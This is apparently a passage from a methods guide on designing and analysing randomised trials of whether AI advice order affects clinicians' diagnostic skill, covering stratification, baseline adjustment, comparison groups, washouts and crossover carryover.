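Experience was well balanced, but sites and prior AI use were not. If doctors from Beth Israel tended to score 5 points higher than the others under either protocol, the imbalance would have given AI-first an advantage of about 1 point, a third of the gap the trial found. There is no particular reason to expect such a difference, but the main analysis did not adjust for site.

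That analysis allowed for differences between doctors but not between sessions. With five doctors per session and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2, and the standard error would be about 10% larger than if the doctors were independent. Everett and colleagues report an ICC of 0.91, but it measures agreement between the people who graded the answers, not similarity within sessions.

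Researchers can assign doctors individually even if the trial uses group sessions, by randomising each doctor first and then booking her into a session for her arm. The analysis should account for clustering by session, because doctors who see the same demonstration may pick up the same habits.

### Stratified randomisation, step by step

Assigning individuals by chance alone can also leave the arms uneven. Suppose half the 240 clinicians are senior, and the trial assigns 80 to each arm without regard to experience. In more than a fifth of such trials, the senior share will differ by at least 10 percentage points between the two AI arms. If senior clinicians score 20 points higher than trainees, a 10-point imbalance shifts the comparison by 2 points, half the four-point skill loss in the earlier example.

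Stratified randomisation prevents this. Researchers divide participants into strata, which are groups that share a trait, and randomise separately within each one.

The best traits for defining strata are those that predict the outcome or may change the protocol's effect. For a trial of skill, four traits are good candidates.

Baseline skill is the strongest variable to stratify by, because people who score well before a trial usually score well after it. In Yan's trial, each 10-point rise in baseline accuracy was associated with 54% higher odds of answering a later case correctly. Stratifying by baseline skill requires marking the baseline test before assigning anyone.

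Experience is worth considering as a stratum because the protocols might affect trainees, who are still learning to diagnose, differently from senior clinicians. Stratifying by experience helps ensure that each arm has enough of both groups to check this. However, experience partly overlaps with baseline skill, and years of experience made no significant difference to scores in Everett and colleagues' trial.

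Prior AI use matters because someone who has consulted a chatbot every day for two years may already have gained or lost the skill the trial measures. In an earlier study with the same cases, 32% of doctors had never used generative AI, compared with only 8% in Everett and colleagues' trial. So a division between weekly and less frequent users would now be more useful than one between users and non-users.

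Sites differ in their patients, training and rules about AI, and stratifying by site helps balance these differences across the arms. It also means that if a hospital leaves the trial halfway through, each arm loses a similar number of people.

After choosing the strata, researchers usually prepare a list of assignments for each one in permuted blocks. Each block contains every arm equally often, in random order. With three arms and blocks of six, a block might be human-first, no AI, AI-first, AI-first, no AI, human-first. The next six people to join the stratum get these assignments in turn. Even if recruitment stops partway through a block, the sizes of any two arms in the stratum differ by at most two people.

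Small blocks keep the arms closest in size but are easy to predict. In a block of three, anyone who knows that the first two people got AI-first and no AI also knows that the third will get human-first. *Practical experience of randomization in cancer trials* recommends blocks large enough to prevent such guesses but small enough to avoid seriously unequal arms partway through. Researchers can also vary the block size at random. A statistician interviewed for *Choosing and evaluating randomisation methods in clinical trials* said that people who don't know a block's size can't tell when it is about to end. Predictability matters more in a trial of advice order than in a placebo-controlled drug trial, because participants know their protocol and may mention it to the staff who recruit others.

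Concealment means that nobody who enrols participants knows which assignment comes next. Without it, a recruiter who believes that AI-first is bad for trainees could delay enrolling a trainee until the next assignment is to another arm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that the people who generate the sequence have no part in enrolment. It also says that predictable rules, such as alternating arms or assigning by hospital number, are not random.

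The companion guideline for trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, advises researchers to keep details such as block sizes in a separate document. It gives the example of a surgical trial in which staff learned the assignment from a central website only once the patient was under anaesthetic. In a trial of skill, the equivalent moment comes after the participant submits the baseline test, because a clinician who already knew that she would be working without AI might put less effort into the test.

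Yan's unconcealed allocation in Excel shows how hard it is to judge a trial that lacks these safeguards. The list of participants was already complete, so Yan could not have chosen whom to enrol based on the next assignment. But a researcher who disliked the first set of numbers could have generated a second. There is no sign that this happened, but having an independent person or a logged computer program make the allocation would have ruled it out.

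Yan also did not randomise who received which version of the advice. In each AI arm, the first 40 participants by number got one version and the next 40 got the other. If the numbers followed the order in which people signed up, one version might have gone to more of the keener students. Adjusting for the version barely changed the main result, so this probably did not matter much.

### When there are too many strata

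Each added factor multiplies the number of strata. A trial of 70 people that used two levels of experience, four levels of prior AI use and two levels of baseline skill would have 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 strata. With an average of 4.4 people in each, a typical stratum would not fill one block of six. Some would be almost empty. Only six of the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial had never used generative AI, and dividing them by experience and baseline skill would leave one or two in each stratum. Adding that trial's six sites would give 96 strata for 70 people. Most strata would then contain one person or nobody, and stratifying would balance the groups little better than simple randomisation.

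There is no agreed limit on the number of strata. *Use of randomisation in clinical trials* reports that trialists gave answers ranging from 1 to 100 when asked how many were too many. Ivers and colleagues cite simulations in which stratification stopped working as the number of strata approached half the number of units, and advice from others to stay below a quarter. For 70 individuals, those limits are 35 and about 17, so 16 strata would fall just within the stricter one. If the same trial assigned 14 sessions instead of individuals, it would have more strata than units.

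The simplest solution is to use fewer strata. Merging the four levels of AI use into two would leave eight strata with almost nine people in each.

Minimisation can balance more traits at once. The computer counts how many people in each arm share the newcomer's traits, and then favours the arm with the lower total. Suppose the next participant is a senior clinician with a low baseline score who uses AI every week:

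| Trait | Already in AI-first | Already in human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 6 | 5 |
| Low baseline score | 5 | 5 |
| Weekly AI user | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

She would go to the human-first arm, which has fewer people like her. If the program always followed this rule, staff could work out some assignments in advance, so it might instead choose that arm with a probability of 80%. Ivers and colleagues report that minimisation balances traits better than stratification does in trials with fewer than about 1,000 participants. They also note that some drug companies and commentators oppose minimisation because it is predictable.

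Researchers can also match people with similar baseline scores and randomise within each pair, or within each trio in a three-arm trial. This balances the arms closely at the start, but when one person leaves, a matched analysis also loses the rest of the pair or trio. In Yan's study, 12.5% of participants missed the test after only two weeks. If the same share dropped out of a matched trial, independently of one another, about 23% of pairs or 33% of trios would be incomplete. Matching is therefore a poor choice for a study that lasts a year.

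If a trial assigns hospitals, the investigators usually know all of them beforehand and can use covariate-constrained randomisation. Twelve hospitals can form three arms of four in 34,650 ways. A computer can check every one, discard those in which the arms differ too much in baseline skill or prior AI use, and pick one of the rest at random.

The last option is to leave some traits out of the assignment and adjust for them in the analysis. Zhang (2024), in *A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials*, shows that strata need not include every important trait, because adjustment can use the information in the traits left out.

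Stratifying the hypothetical trial by its 12 hospitals and two levels each of baseline skill, experience and prior AI use would make 96 strata with an average of 2.5 clinicians in each. It would be better to stratify only by hospital and baseline skill, dividing each hospital's 20 clinicians at their median score to make 24 strata of ten. In each stratum, nine clinicians are randomly divided equally among the three arms and one is left over. The 24 left over are then randomly divided eight to an arm, which gives 80 clinicians in each. The analysis can adjust for experience, prior AI use and the exact baseline score.

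### How much stratification gains, and how to analyse it

The gain from stratifying depends on how well the chosen traits predict the outcome. *Model-Robust Inference for Clinical Trials that Improve Precision by Stratified Randomization* (2019) reanalysed three trials of treatments for substance use disorder. Stratification and adjustment together reduced the variance of the estimates by between 1% and 36%. A 36% reduction improves precision about as much as recruiting 56% more people.

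Adjustment can greatly increase the chance of detecting an effect, even without stratification. Kahan, Jairath and colleagues (2014), in *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials*, simulated trials based on 12 outcomes from eight medical studies. Each trial had an 80% chance of detecting the effect without adjustment. Adjusting for traits known to predict the outcome raised the median chance to 92.6%. Adjusting for three irrelevant traits lowered the chance to 78.5% at worst, so including a few doubtful traits does little harm unless the sample is small. In Zhang's simulations, stratification made little difference once the analysis adjusted for all the important traits. For a trial with 240 people and a good baseline test, stratification therefore mainly protects against starting with badly unbalanced groups.

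Researchers who stratify also have to account for the strata when they calculate standard errors. Kahan and Morris explain in *Stratified randomisation* (2011) that balancing the arms makes their average scores correlated. If one arm gets several strong clinicians from a stratum, the others get a similar number, so the averages differ less by chance. The ordinary formula ignores this correlation and gives a standard error that is too large.

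Suppose the strata account for 30% of the variance in scores in the hypothetical trial. An analysis that ignores the strata still gives a standard error of 1.9 points, but the correct standard error is 1.9 × √0.7, or about 1.6. For an observed difference of 3.5 points, the 95% interval would run from −0.2 to 7.2 without accounting for the strata and from 0.4 to 6.6 after accounting for them, so an analyst who ignored them would miss a statistically significant difference. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of treatments for infected fluid around the lungs in which this mistake would have made the standard errors 14% to 15% too large and reduced the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to 59%.

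Stratified assignment reduces the true uncertainty, and adjusting for the strata makes the reported standard error reflect that reduction. This is consistent with Zhang's conclusion that adjusting only for the strata does not improve efficiency, because the adjustment does not reduce the true uncertainty any further. A further reduction requires new information, such as the exact baseline score in place of a high or low category.

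In practice, the analyst can fit a regression of this form:

later unassisted score = arm + stratum + baseline score + experience + prior AI use

"Stratum" here means a separate term for each of the 24 combinations of hospital and baseline level. Separate terms for hospital and for baseline level would usually be enough. However, *Adjusting for multiple prognostic factors in the analysis of randomised trials* found in simulations that this simpler model produced too few significant differences when the effect of one trait depended strongly on another and the strata were of similar size. The method for calculating standard errors should also reflect how the trial assigned people, as *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) advises.

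Researchers should choose the adjustment variables before they see the results. According to Kahan and colleagues, reviews have found that 16% to 31% of trials chose them using the data, for example by adjusting for whichever traits happened to differ between the arms. This can distort the false positive rate. It would be especially tempting in a trial of advice order, where researchers may measure a dozen attitudes towards AI at the start and find that one or two differ by chance.

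## Baseline tests and comparison groups

Researchers use "baseline" for both a participant's skill before the trial and the condition against which they compare a protocol. Yan uses "baseline items" for the six cases that student teachers judged before the main session and, in one heading, "no-AI baseline group" for the arm that never saw AI. Below, "baseline" means only starting skill, and "comparison group" means the condition a protocol is compared against. The comparison group determines what a trial's estimates mean, and the baseline mainly affects how precise they are.

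### Building the test

A baseline test should measure the same thing as the later tests. For the 240 clinicians in the hypothetical trial, that means diagnosing new written cases with ordinary reference works but no AI. They should take the test before they are assigned to an arm, as Clifton and Clifton (2019) recommend in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*. Yan tested the student teachers after assigning them, so if any of them knew their arm and tried less hard because of it, adjusting for their baseline scores would have distorted the comparison.

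No participant should see the same case twice, even with the details changed. A clinician who remembers a 62-year-old woman with a swollen calf after a knee replacement will find it easy to assess a 58-year-old man with the same symptom after a hip replacement. Trattner recommends checking for overlap in both wording and meaning, and having people review the results.

Developing good test cases takes a lot of work. Yan started with 40 candidate cases, including ten for the baseline test and ten for the test two weeks later. Seven experts rated them, eight students described how they understood and answered them, and 48 people took part in a pilot. A case became a priority for revision if fewer than 80% of the experts agreed with either part of the intended answer, or if they saw another equally defensible answer. The final baseline test had six cases.

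A pilot also shows whether the test is too easy or too hard. If every clinician gets half the cases right whatever protocol she has followed, a loss of 8 percentage points on the other half would lower her total score by only 4. Clinicians who already score 97% have almost no room to improve, so a protocol that builds skill would appear to do nothing for them. Very hard cases also hide losses, because people who are already guessing cannot do much worse.

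### Rotating the forms

Since each test needs new cases, researchers need several versions, or forms, of equal difficulty. They will rarely manage this exactly. Suppose form A is 5 points easier than form B, and clinicians' skill falls by 2 points between two tests:

| Who takes which form | First test | Second test | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes A, then B | 72% | 65% | −7 |
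| Everyone takes B, then A | 67% | 70% | +3 |
| Half take each order | 69.5% | 67.5% | −2 |

If two test forms differ in difficulty, the same loss of skill can look like a large loss or an improvement, depending on which form came first. Rotating the order of the forms across participants makes this error cancel out of the average. Yan gave everyone the same six cases at the start and another six at the end. This was fair to all three arms, but a change in scores between the two tests is weak evidence that anyone gained or lost skill.

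The hypothetical trial has five tests, so it needs five forms. Researchers can arrange the forms in five sequences, so that each form appears once at each test, and randomly assign 48 clinicians to each sequence, or about 16 per arm. They have to assign the sequences at enrolment because clinicians take the first form before being randomised to an arm.

Rotating the order of test forms corrects group averages for differences in difficulty, but it does not correct individual scores. A clinician who took the easiest form first will still seem to have declined, so the analysis should include a term for test form. Rotation also cannot separate a change in skill from the effect of practice at taking the tests.

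### Adjusting for the baseline score

Researchers could ignore the baseline and compare later scores, or subtract it and compare changes. Analysis of covariance is usually better than either. It fits this equation:

later score = constant + *a* × baseline score + *b* × arm

If "arm" is 1 for AI-first and 0 for no AI, *b* is the estimated effect of the AI-first protocol. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, illustrate the method with a trial of acupuncture for shoulder pain in 52 patients. On a 100-point scale where higher is better, the fitted equation was:

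later score = 24 + 0.71 × baseline score + 12.7 × group

A patient who started at 50 would therefore reach about 59.5 with sham acupuncture and 72.2 with the real kind.

The three methods differ only in how much of the baseline they subtract from the later score. Comparing later scores subtracts none of it (*a* = 0), comparing changes subtracts all of it (*a* = 1), and analysis of covariance estimates the best fraction from the data. If both tests have variance σ² and their scores have correlation ρ, the variance that remains is:

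σ² × (1 + *a*² − 2*a*ρ)

Setting *a* to 0 gives σ², and setting it to 1 gives 2(1 − ρ)σ². The expression is smallest when *a* equals ρ, which gives (1 − ρ²)σ². The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to this variance:

| Correlation ρ | Later scores only | Change scores, 2(1 − ρ) | Analysis of covariance, 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
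| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When baseline and later scores have a correlation of 0.6, analysis of covariance cuts the required sample by 36%. In Vickers and Altman's example, a trial would need 85 patients to compare later scores, 68 to compare changes and 54 for analysis of covariance. Comparing changes is worse than ignoring the baseline when the correlation is below 0.5, because subtracting a noisy score adds more variation than it removes.

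In the hypothetical trial, a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the standard error of the difference between two arms from 1.9 points to 1.5. With the same number of clinicians, the chance of detecting a four-point loss of skill would rise from about 56% to 75%.

A correlation of 0.6 between baseline and later scores may not be realistic. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 such correlations in 20 trials. The average was 0.50, and it fell by about 0.003 for each month between the tests. Those scores were patients' reports of things like pain and quality of life, so they are only a rough guide to diagnostic skill. Walters and colleagues advise caution in planning. Researchers who assumed a correlation of 0.7 and got 0.5 would have recruited about a third too few people.

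The correlation between baseline and later skill tests depends heavily on the number of cases in each test. Suppose clinicians' true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and nobody's skill changes between tests. Luck on individual cases would limit the correlation to about 0.2 with six cases per test, 0.3 with ten and 0.6 with 30. A six-case baseline would then reduce the required sample size by only about 5%. Thirty cases is a lot to ask of a busy clinician before the trial starts, but she could do them over several days.

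The equation above is for average scores. Analysts who model each answer as right or wrong will probably use logistic regression, which produces an odds ratio, and adjusting for baseline can change what that ratio means. FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) gives an example in which a drug multiplies the odds of success by 8.0 in each of two groups of patients but by only 4.8 in the groups combined, even though there is no confounding. One remedy is to use the fitted model to predict every participant's chance of a right answer under each arm, average the predictions for each arm and subtract one average from the other. The result is in percentage points, which are easier for a hospital to interpret than an odds ratio.

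### Regression to the mean

A baseline score reflects both skill and luck. Clinicians with very high scores have usually had some good luck that is unlikely to repeat, so their next scores tend to be closer to the average (regression to the mean).

Suppose the average is 70% on both tests and the correlation is 0.6. Clinicians who scored 90% at baseline will average 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82% on the second test, and those who scored 50% will average 58%. An observer might conclude that a year of using AI had made the best clinicians worse and the weakest ones better, although nobody's skill had changed. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), this effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only people selected for their baseline scores.

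To find out whether AI harms strong clinicians more than weak ones, researchers need to compare strong clinicians in one arm with equally strong clinicians in another, for example by adding an interaction between arm and baseline to the model. Plotting everyone's change against their baseline doesn't answer this question. Clifton and Clifton show that the two are almost always correlated, whether or not a treatment works. If baseline and follow-up scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between change and baseline is about −0.45.

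Regression to the mean also explains why change scores don't correct for an unlucky assignment. Suppose the AI-first arm happens to start 3 points behind the no-AI arm and the protocol has no effect. With a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and later scores, the AI-first arm will probably finish 1.8 points behind (0.6 × 3). Comparing later scores would then give an apparent loss of 1.8 points, and comparing changes would give an apparent gain of 1.2. Analysis of covariance adjusts for the 1.8 points expected from the baseline gap, which correctly leaves no difference.

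A cruder mistake is to test each arm against its own baseline and compare which changes are significant. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, describe this mistake in a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream. Wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the placebo (p = 0.11). The researchers took this as evidence that the cream worked, although the difference between the two groups was not significant.

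In a trial with three arms, testing each arm separately for improvement can suggest a difference between arms more than half the time when none exists. Suppose clinicians in all three arms improve equally, and each arm's test has a 50% chance of detecting it. The chance that all three tests agree is 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 25%. The other 75% of the time, at least one arm will seem to have improved while another will not.

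### Four comparison groups

Even a precise estimate can answer the wrong question if the comparison group is a poor choice. A trial of advice order has four main candidates:

| Comparison group | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the same cases without AI | Whether AI use leaves people with less skill than the practice it replaces | Whether people learned anything from the cases |
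| No additional practice | Whether working through cases with AI adds to skill or reduces it | Whether people would have learned more without AI |
| AI on demand, as in normal work | Whether a fixed order is better than letting people use AI as they like | Whether AI use in general causes deskilling |
| AI alone | Whether the person adds anything to the AI's accuracy | Anything about unassisted skill |

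The group that decides without AI should get the same cases, reference works, feedback and opportunities to revise as the AI arms. Even small mismatches matter. In Yan's study, the human-first arm was not prompted to reread the case, while the other two arms were. Yan therefore treats the no-AI arm as a benchmark and does not attribute its differences from the human-first arm purely to AI.

The hypothetical trial would include a group of clinicians who take the unassisted tests and treat their usual patients but skip the 520 weekly cases. Their scores would help explain a gap between the AI-first and no-AI arms. Suppose the AI-first arm ends the year at 71% and the no-AI arm at 75%. If the group that skipped the cases scored 69%, the AI-first clinicians learned something from the cases, but less than they would have learned working alone. If that group scored 73%, doing the cases with AI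 left clinicians worse off than not doing them at all, which is a much stronger reason for concern.

Many hospital managers will care most about the comparison with AI on demand, because their staff already consult chatbots when they choose to. It is also the hardest comparison to interpret, because on-demand use can itself reduce skill. Suppose clinicians with free access use AI on half their cases and lose 2 points of unassisted skill, while AI-first clinicians lose 4. The difference between the groups would be 2 points, which is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to impose the AI-first protocol but only half of the skill that AI-first clinicians lose.

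The AI-alone group consists of the AI's own answers to the same cases, which researchers score without involving any participants. Wang and Baiocchi note that an AI can also run on cases where participants don't see its output, so its recommendations are recorded for those cases too. If the AI in the hypothetical trial is right on 80% of cases, clinicians who reach 82% with its help do slightly better than it does alone, but this doesn't show how well they would do without it.

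Scoring a chatbot fairly can be difficult. Everett and colleagues asked doctors for up to three next steps, but their system suggested seven without ranking them, so the graders had to assume that the first three were its best. A different rule might have raised or lowered the AI's average score, and so changed how much the doctors appeared to add.

Each extra group also reduces precision. If the 240 clinicians formed four arms of 60 instead of three of 80, the standard error of each unadjusted difference would rise from 1.9 points to 2.2. Comparing two AI protocols with two other groups also produces four results, and Trattner advises researchers to name the most important one in advance. For a trial about long-run skill, comparisons with the no-AI group should come first. The best fourth arm is probably a group with no additional practice if the aim is to understand a loss of skill, or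 AI on demand if the aim is to advise a hospital.

### Participants who already use AI

Wang and Baiocchi define the skilling effect by comparison with people who have never had the algorithm. Such people are becoming hard to find, as first-time users of generative AI fell from 32% of participants in the earlier trial to 8% in the trial by Everett and colleagues a year later. Both groups had volunteered for studies of AI, so the figures may not represent doctors in general, but the trend is unlikely to be limited to volunteers.

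Unaided doctors scored 74% and 75% on identical cases in the two trials. This is only mildly reassuring about the effect of ordinary AI use, because the trials had different doctors and graders.

Prior use makes an unassisted baseline hard to interpret. Suppose all the participants already use AI every day. They would have scored 75% if they had never used it, and now score 71%. The trial then tells half of them to carry on with AI and the other half to stop. What it finds depends on whether lost skill comes back:

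| Skill after stopping AI | AI-first arm at month twelve | No-AI arm at month twelve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns completely | 71% | 75% | −4 |
| Returns halfway | 71% | 73% | −2 |
| Does not return | 71% | 71% | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying outcome for the clinicians, yet it makes the AI look harmless. Adjusting for baseline cannot correct this, because both arms start at 71%. Among experienced users, such a trial measures the effect of continuing with AI compared with stopping, which is useful to know but is not the effect of starting.

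One possible response is an AI-free run-in, a period before assignment in which nobody uses AI. Drug researchers use run-ins for other reasons. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* describes blood-pressure trials in which run-ins of 4 to 8 weeks removed regression to the mean. Patients often enter such trials because of an unusually high reading, and their readings have time to settle by the end of the run-in. A skill trial that enrolled clinicians because of a low test score could also use a run-in this way, with a second test as the baseline.

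A run-in is a less convincing way to deal with prior AI use. It may break clinicians' habit of waiting for a suggestion, so that the baseline reflects how they work alone rather than how they cope with suddenly losing a tool. But a month of unassisted work is also practice. If it restores some of the lost skill, participants will start the trial more skilled than they are in their normal work, and the trial will measure what happens in the AI arms when people return to AI after a break. If it restores none, the problem in the table's last row remains.

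A run-in also changes who takes part. The heaviest users are the most likely to refuse a month without AI, or to cheat. Losing them before assignment does not bias the comparison between arms, but the results will apply mainly to people who can easily do without AI, whose skills may be the least at risk.

For the hypothetical trial, a long run-in would probably do more harm than good. It would be better to record how often, for how long and for which tasks each clinician has used AI, and to plan an analysis of whether the effect differs with prior use. Yan recorded prior use and found that use for teaching tasks differed between the arms after exclusions (p = 0.032). Adjusting for this difference did not remove the main result.

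Such an analysis can compare heavy users with light ones, but it will provide little evidence about people who are new to AI. If 8% of the 240 clinicians had never used it, that group would have about 19 people, or six per arm, and the standard error of a difference between two arms would be about 7 points. Researchers who want to know how starting to use AI affects skill will have to recruit new users deliberately, perhaps among students who have not yet begun to diagnose patients, though results from students may not apply to experienced doctors.

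## Washout periods: what they can and cannot remove

A washout comes after participants have started their assigned protocol, whereas a run-in comes before. Researchers use washouts to let participants forget particular cases, to let them lose habits from an earlier protocol, and to find out whether a drop in skill is temporary. These purposes need different intervals, and a washout cannot remove a lasting loss of skill.

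### Forgetting the cases

In many studies of medical AI, the same clinicians judge the same cases twice, once with AI and once without. This keeps differences in clinicians' ability and case difficulty out of the comparison, but clinicians who remember a case may just repeat their earlier answer.

The usual remedy is a waiting period, but researchers disagree about how long it should be. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) examined 29 experiments that compared clinicians with and without machine-learning tools. The shortest washout was 2 to 6 hours and the longest two months, with most between 7 and 28 days. Washouts vary even more in pathology. *Technical and Diagnostic Issues in Whole Slide Imaging Published Validation Studies* covered 45 studies comparing microscopes with digital slides and found washouts from 7 days to 2 years,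 while 13 of the studies reported none.

Official advice also differs. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, recommends at least four weeks between sessions that repeat cases and asks companies that want a different interval to justify it with data. The College of American Pathologists recommends at least two weeks, according to *Validation of digital microscopy*.

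Many imaging studies wait about as long as FDA recommends, or longer. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which ten radiologists read scans from 107 patients with and without AI, two months apart. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, an average of 45 days apart. When they had AI, they looked at its marks before the original images. Half the scans had at least one false alarm. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Repeating the cases let the researchers see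 how the AI changed the same person's opinion of the same blood vessel.

Several experiments have tested how well radiologists remember images. Participants saw a mixture of old and new X-rays and had to say which they had seen before, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Participants | Images | Interval | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 radiologists | Chest X-rays | None | 65% |
| 24 radiologists | Chest X-rays | 1 to 3 days | 67% |
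| 11 radiologists | X-rays of various bones and joints | None | 72% |
| The same 11 | X-rays of various bones and joints | 50 days on average | 50% |

The 24 radiologists took part in a study by Ryan and others. The other results come from *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2016). Its participants knew that a memory test was coming, but saw each image for only three seconds. Clinicians making a diagnosis are not usually trying to remember the images, but they look at them for much longer, which should help them remember.

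Pathologists seem to remember more. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists looked at slides and later tried to pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. They recalled 40% after two weeks and 31% after four, which the researchers thought was enough to cause significant bias. However, a recall rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false recognition. After the 50-day interval, the radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues said they had seen 47% of the old X-rays before, but also 47% of the new ones.

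A participant can also be influenced by a case without recognising it. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) describes a study by Kallergi in which two readers assessed scans of patients with thyroid cancer, then read them again within two days with extra images. The readers insisted they did not remember the scans, but their two sets of results were similar. When they repeated the second task a month later, the results differed significantly from both earlier sets. With only two readers, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that asking participants whether they remember a case is not enough to rule out memory effects.

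Unusual details make a case harder to forget. Haygood, a radiologist, has accidentally dictated a second report on a normal chest X-ray immediately after the first, but recognised another patient's X-ray after four years because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel for an artery in the bone. A written case about a swollen calf after a knee replacement may be more like the second X-ray, so washout periods that are long enough for chest X-rays could be too short for written cases.

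Haygood and Evans think a washout of three or four weeks is probably adequate for images and more than seven weeks is probably unnecessary. They put more emphasis on counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each condition, so that memory helps both conditions equally. But in a trial of advice order, memory can make the two protocols more alike. A clinician who started with AI-first may remember the AI's answer when she has to write her own in the second session, and one who started with human-first may remember his own diagnosis when the AI's appears. If the protocols differed by 10 points in the first session and memory halved the difference in the second, the average difference would be 7.5 points, even with counterbalancing.

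A longer washout also has a drawback, as Nuutinen and Leskelä point out, because participants may gain experience or revise their diagnostic criteria in the meantime.

### Using new cases instead

Participants who never see a case twice don't need a washout period to forget earlier cases. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment with this design and two that repeated cases. Across the three experiments, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of chest diseases from X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history.

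In the design without repeats, each radiologist worked through all four combinations of AI and clinical history in random order, with 15 different patients in each. Because no radiologist saw the same patient twice, the design needed no washout for memory. The researchers assigned patients to conditions at random, so differences in difficulty between the sets of patients should average out.

The researchers also wanted to know how each radiologist combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion, so they needed both opinions on the same patient. In a second design, radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The researchers then checked whether the AI's earlier predictions still influenced them. Radiologists moved towards a prediction on the screen, but not towards one they had seen only in a previous session. This is better evidence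 than a recognition test because it directly measures whether old advice affects new decisions.

The hypothetical trial of 240 clinicians uses new cases every week and a different test form each time, so it needs no washout for memory. Clinicians may still apply what they learned from an earlier embolism to a new one, but that is part of the skill the trial is meant to measure.

### Losing habits from the earlier protocol

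Giving participants new cases does not remove the habits they formed under the first protocol. A clinician who has spent six months waiting for the AI's suggestion may form weaker first impressions when she switches to the human-first protocol. In a crossover trial, where each participant uses both protocols, this carryover can distort the comparison.

Suppose 160 clinicians each use one protocol for six months and the other for the next six, with half starting on each. The outcome is accuracy with AI. Let *A* be accuracy under AI-first and *H* accuracy under human-first, both among clinicians who have not used the other protocol. Let *p* be any change in accuracy that affects everyone in the second period, such as improvement with practice. Let *c*₁ be the carryover into the second period from AI-first, and *c*₂ the carryover from human-first.

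| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first, then human-first | *A* | *H* + *p* + *c*₁ |
| Human-first, then AI-first | *H* | *A* + *p* + *c*₂ |

The usual estimate takes the AI-first score minus the human-first score in each row and averages the two results:

estimate = ½ × [(*A* − *H* − *p* − *c*₁) + (*A* + *p* + *c*₂ − *H*)]

estimate = (*A* − *H*) − ½ × (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

The change that affects everyone, *p*, cancels out. FDA likewise says that the effects of particular reading sessions cancel in a crossover. But carryover cancels only if it is the same for both protocols. Otherwise, the estimate equals the true difference minus half the difference in carryover.

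Suppose accuracy is 83% with AI-first and 80% with human-first, a true advantage of 3 points for AI-first. Everyone gains 2 points from practice in the second period. Six months of AI-first also weakens clinicians' own diagnostic ability, which costs them 4 points when they switch to human-first. Human-first has no carryover:

| Order | First period | Second period | AI-first minus human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
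| AI-first, then human-first | 83% | 80 + 2 − 4 = 78% | +5 |
| Human-first, then AI-first | 80% | 83 + 2 = 85% | +5 |

The estimate is 3 − ½ × (−4) = 5 points. AI-first looks better than it is because the harm it did to clinicians' skill lowers their human-first scores. The two groups also agree exactly, which an analyst might take as a sign of reliability. If AI-first were really 1 point worse, the same carryover would make it look 1 point better.

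Equal carryover would not bias the estimated difference between the protocols, but it could hide harm. If both protocols had a carryover of −4 points, the estimated difference of 3 points would be correct even though clinicians were losing skill under both.

A long enough washout between the periods would solve the problem if the habits faded. For a drug, researchers can estimate the necessary time from its half-life, since only about 3% remains after five half-lives. There is no comparable figure for a habit of waiting for the AI, and the four-week rule for imaging studies does not provide one because it concerns memory of images.

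A trial could instead start clinicians on the second protocol immediately and exclude the first month or two from the analysis. They would practise the new routine while the old one faded. This could work well for habits such as where clinicians look first, but not for knowledge they have lost and do not regain.

### Why a test for carryover does not solve the problem

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage analysis that became standard for crossover trials. Researchers first test for carryover by adding each participant's two scores and comparing the average totals between the two groups. In the example, the totals are 83 + 78 = 161 and 80 + 85 = 165. The difference of −4 equals *c*₁ − *c*₂, because everything else appears in both totals.

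If this difference is significant, usually at the 10% level, researchers discard the second period and compare only the first-period scores. Otherwise, they use the ordinary crossover estimate. In the example, the first-period comparison gives the correct 3-point advantage.

One problem is that the test often misses carryover. A crossover is precise because each participant serves as her own comparison, but the test for carryover compares totals between different people. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points in each period and a correlation of 0.6 between periods. With 80 clinicians in each group, the standard errors are:

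| Quantity | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Crossover estimate | 0.85 points |
| First-period difference | 1.9 points |
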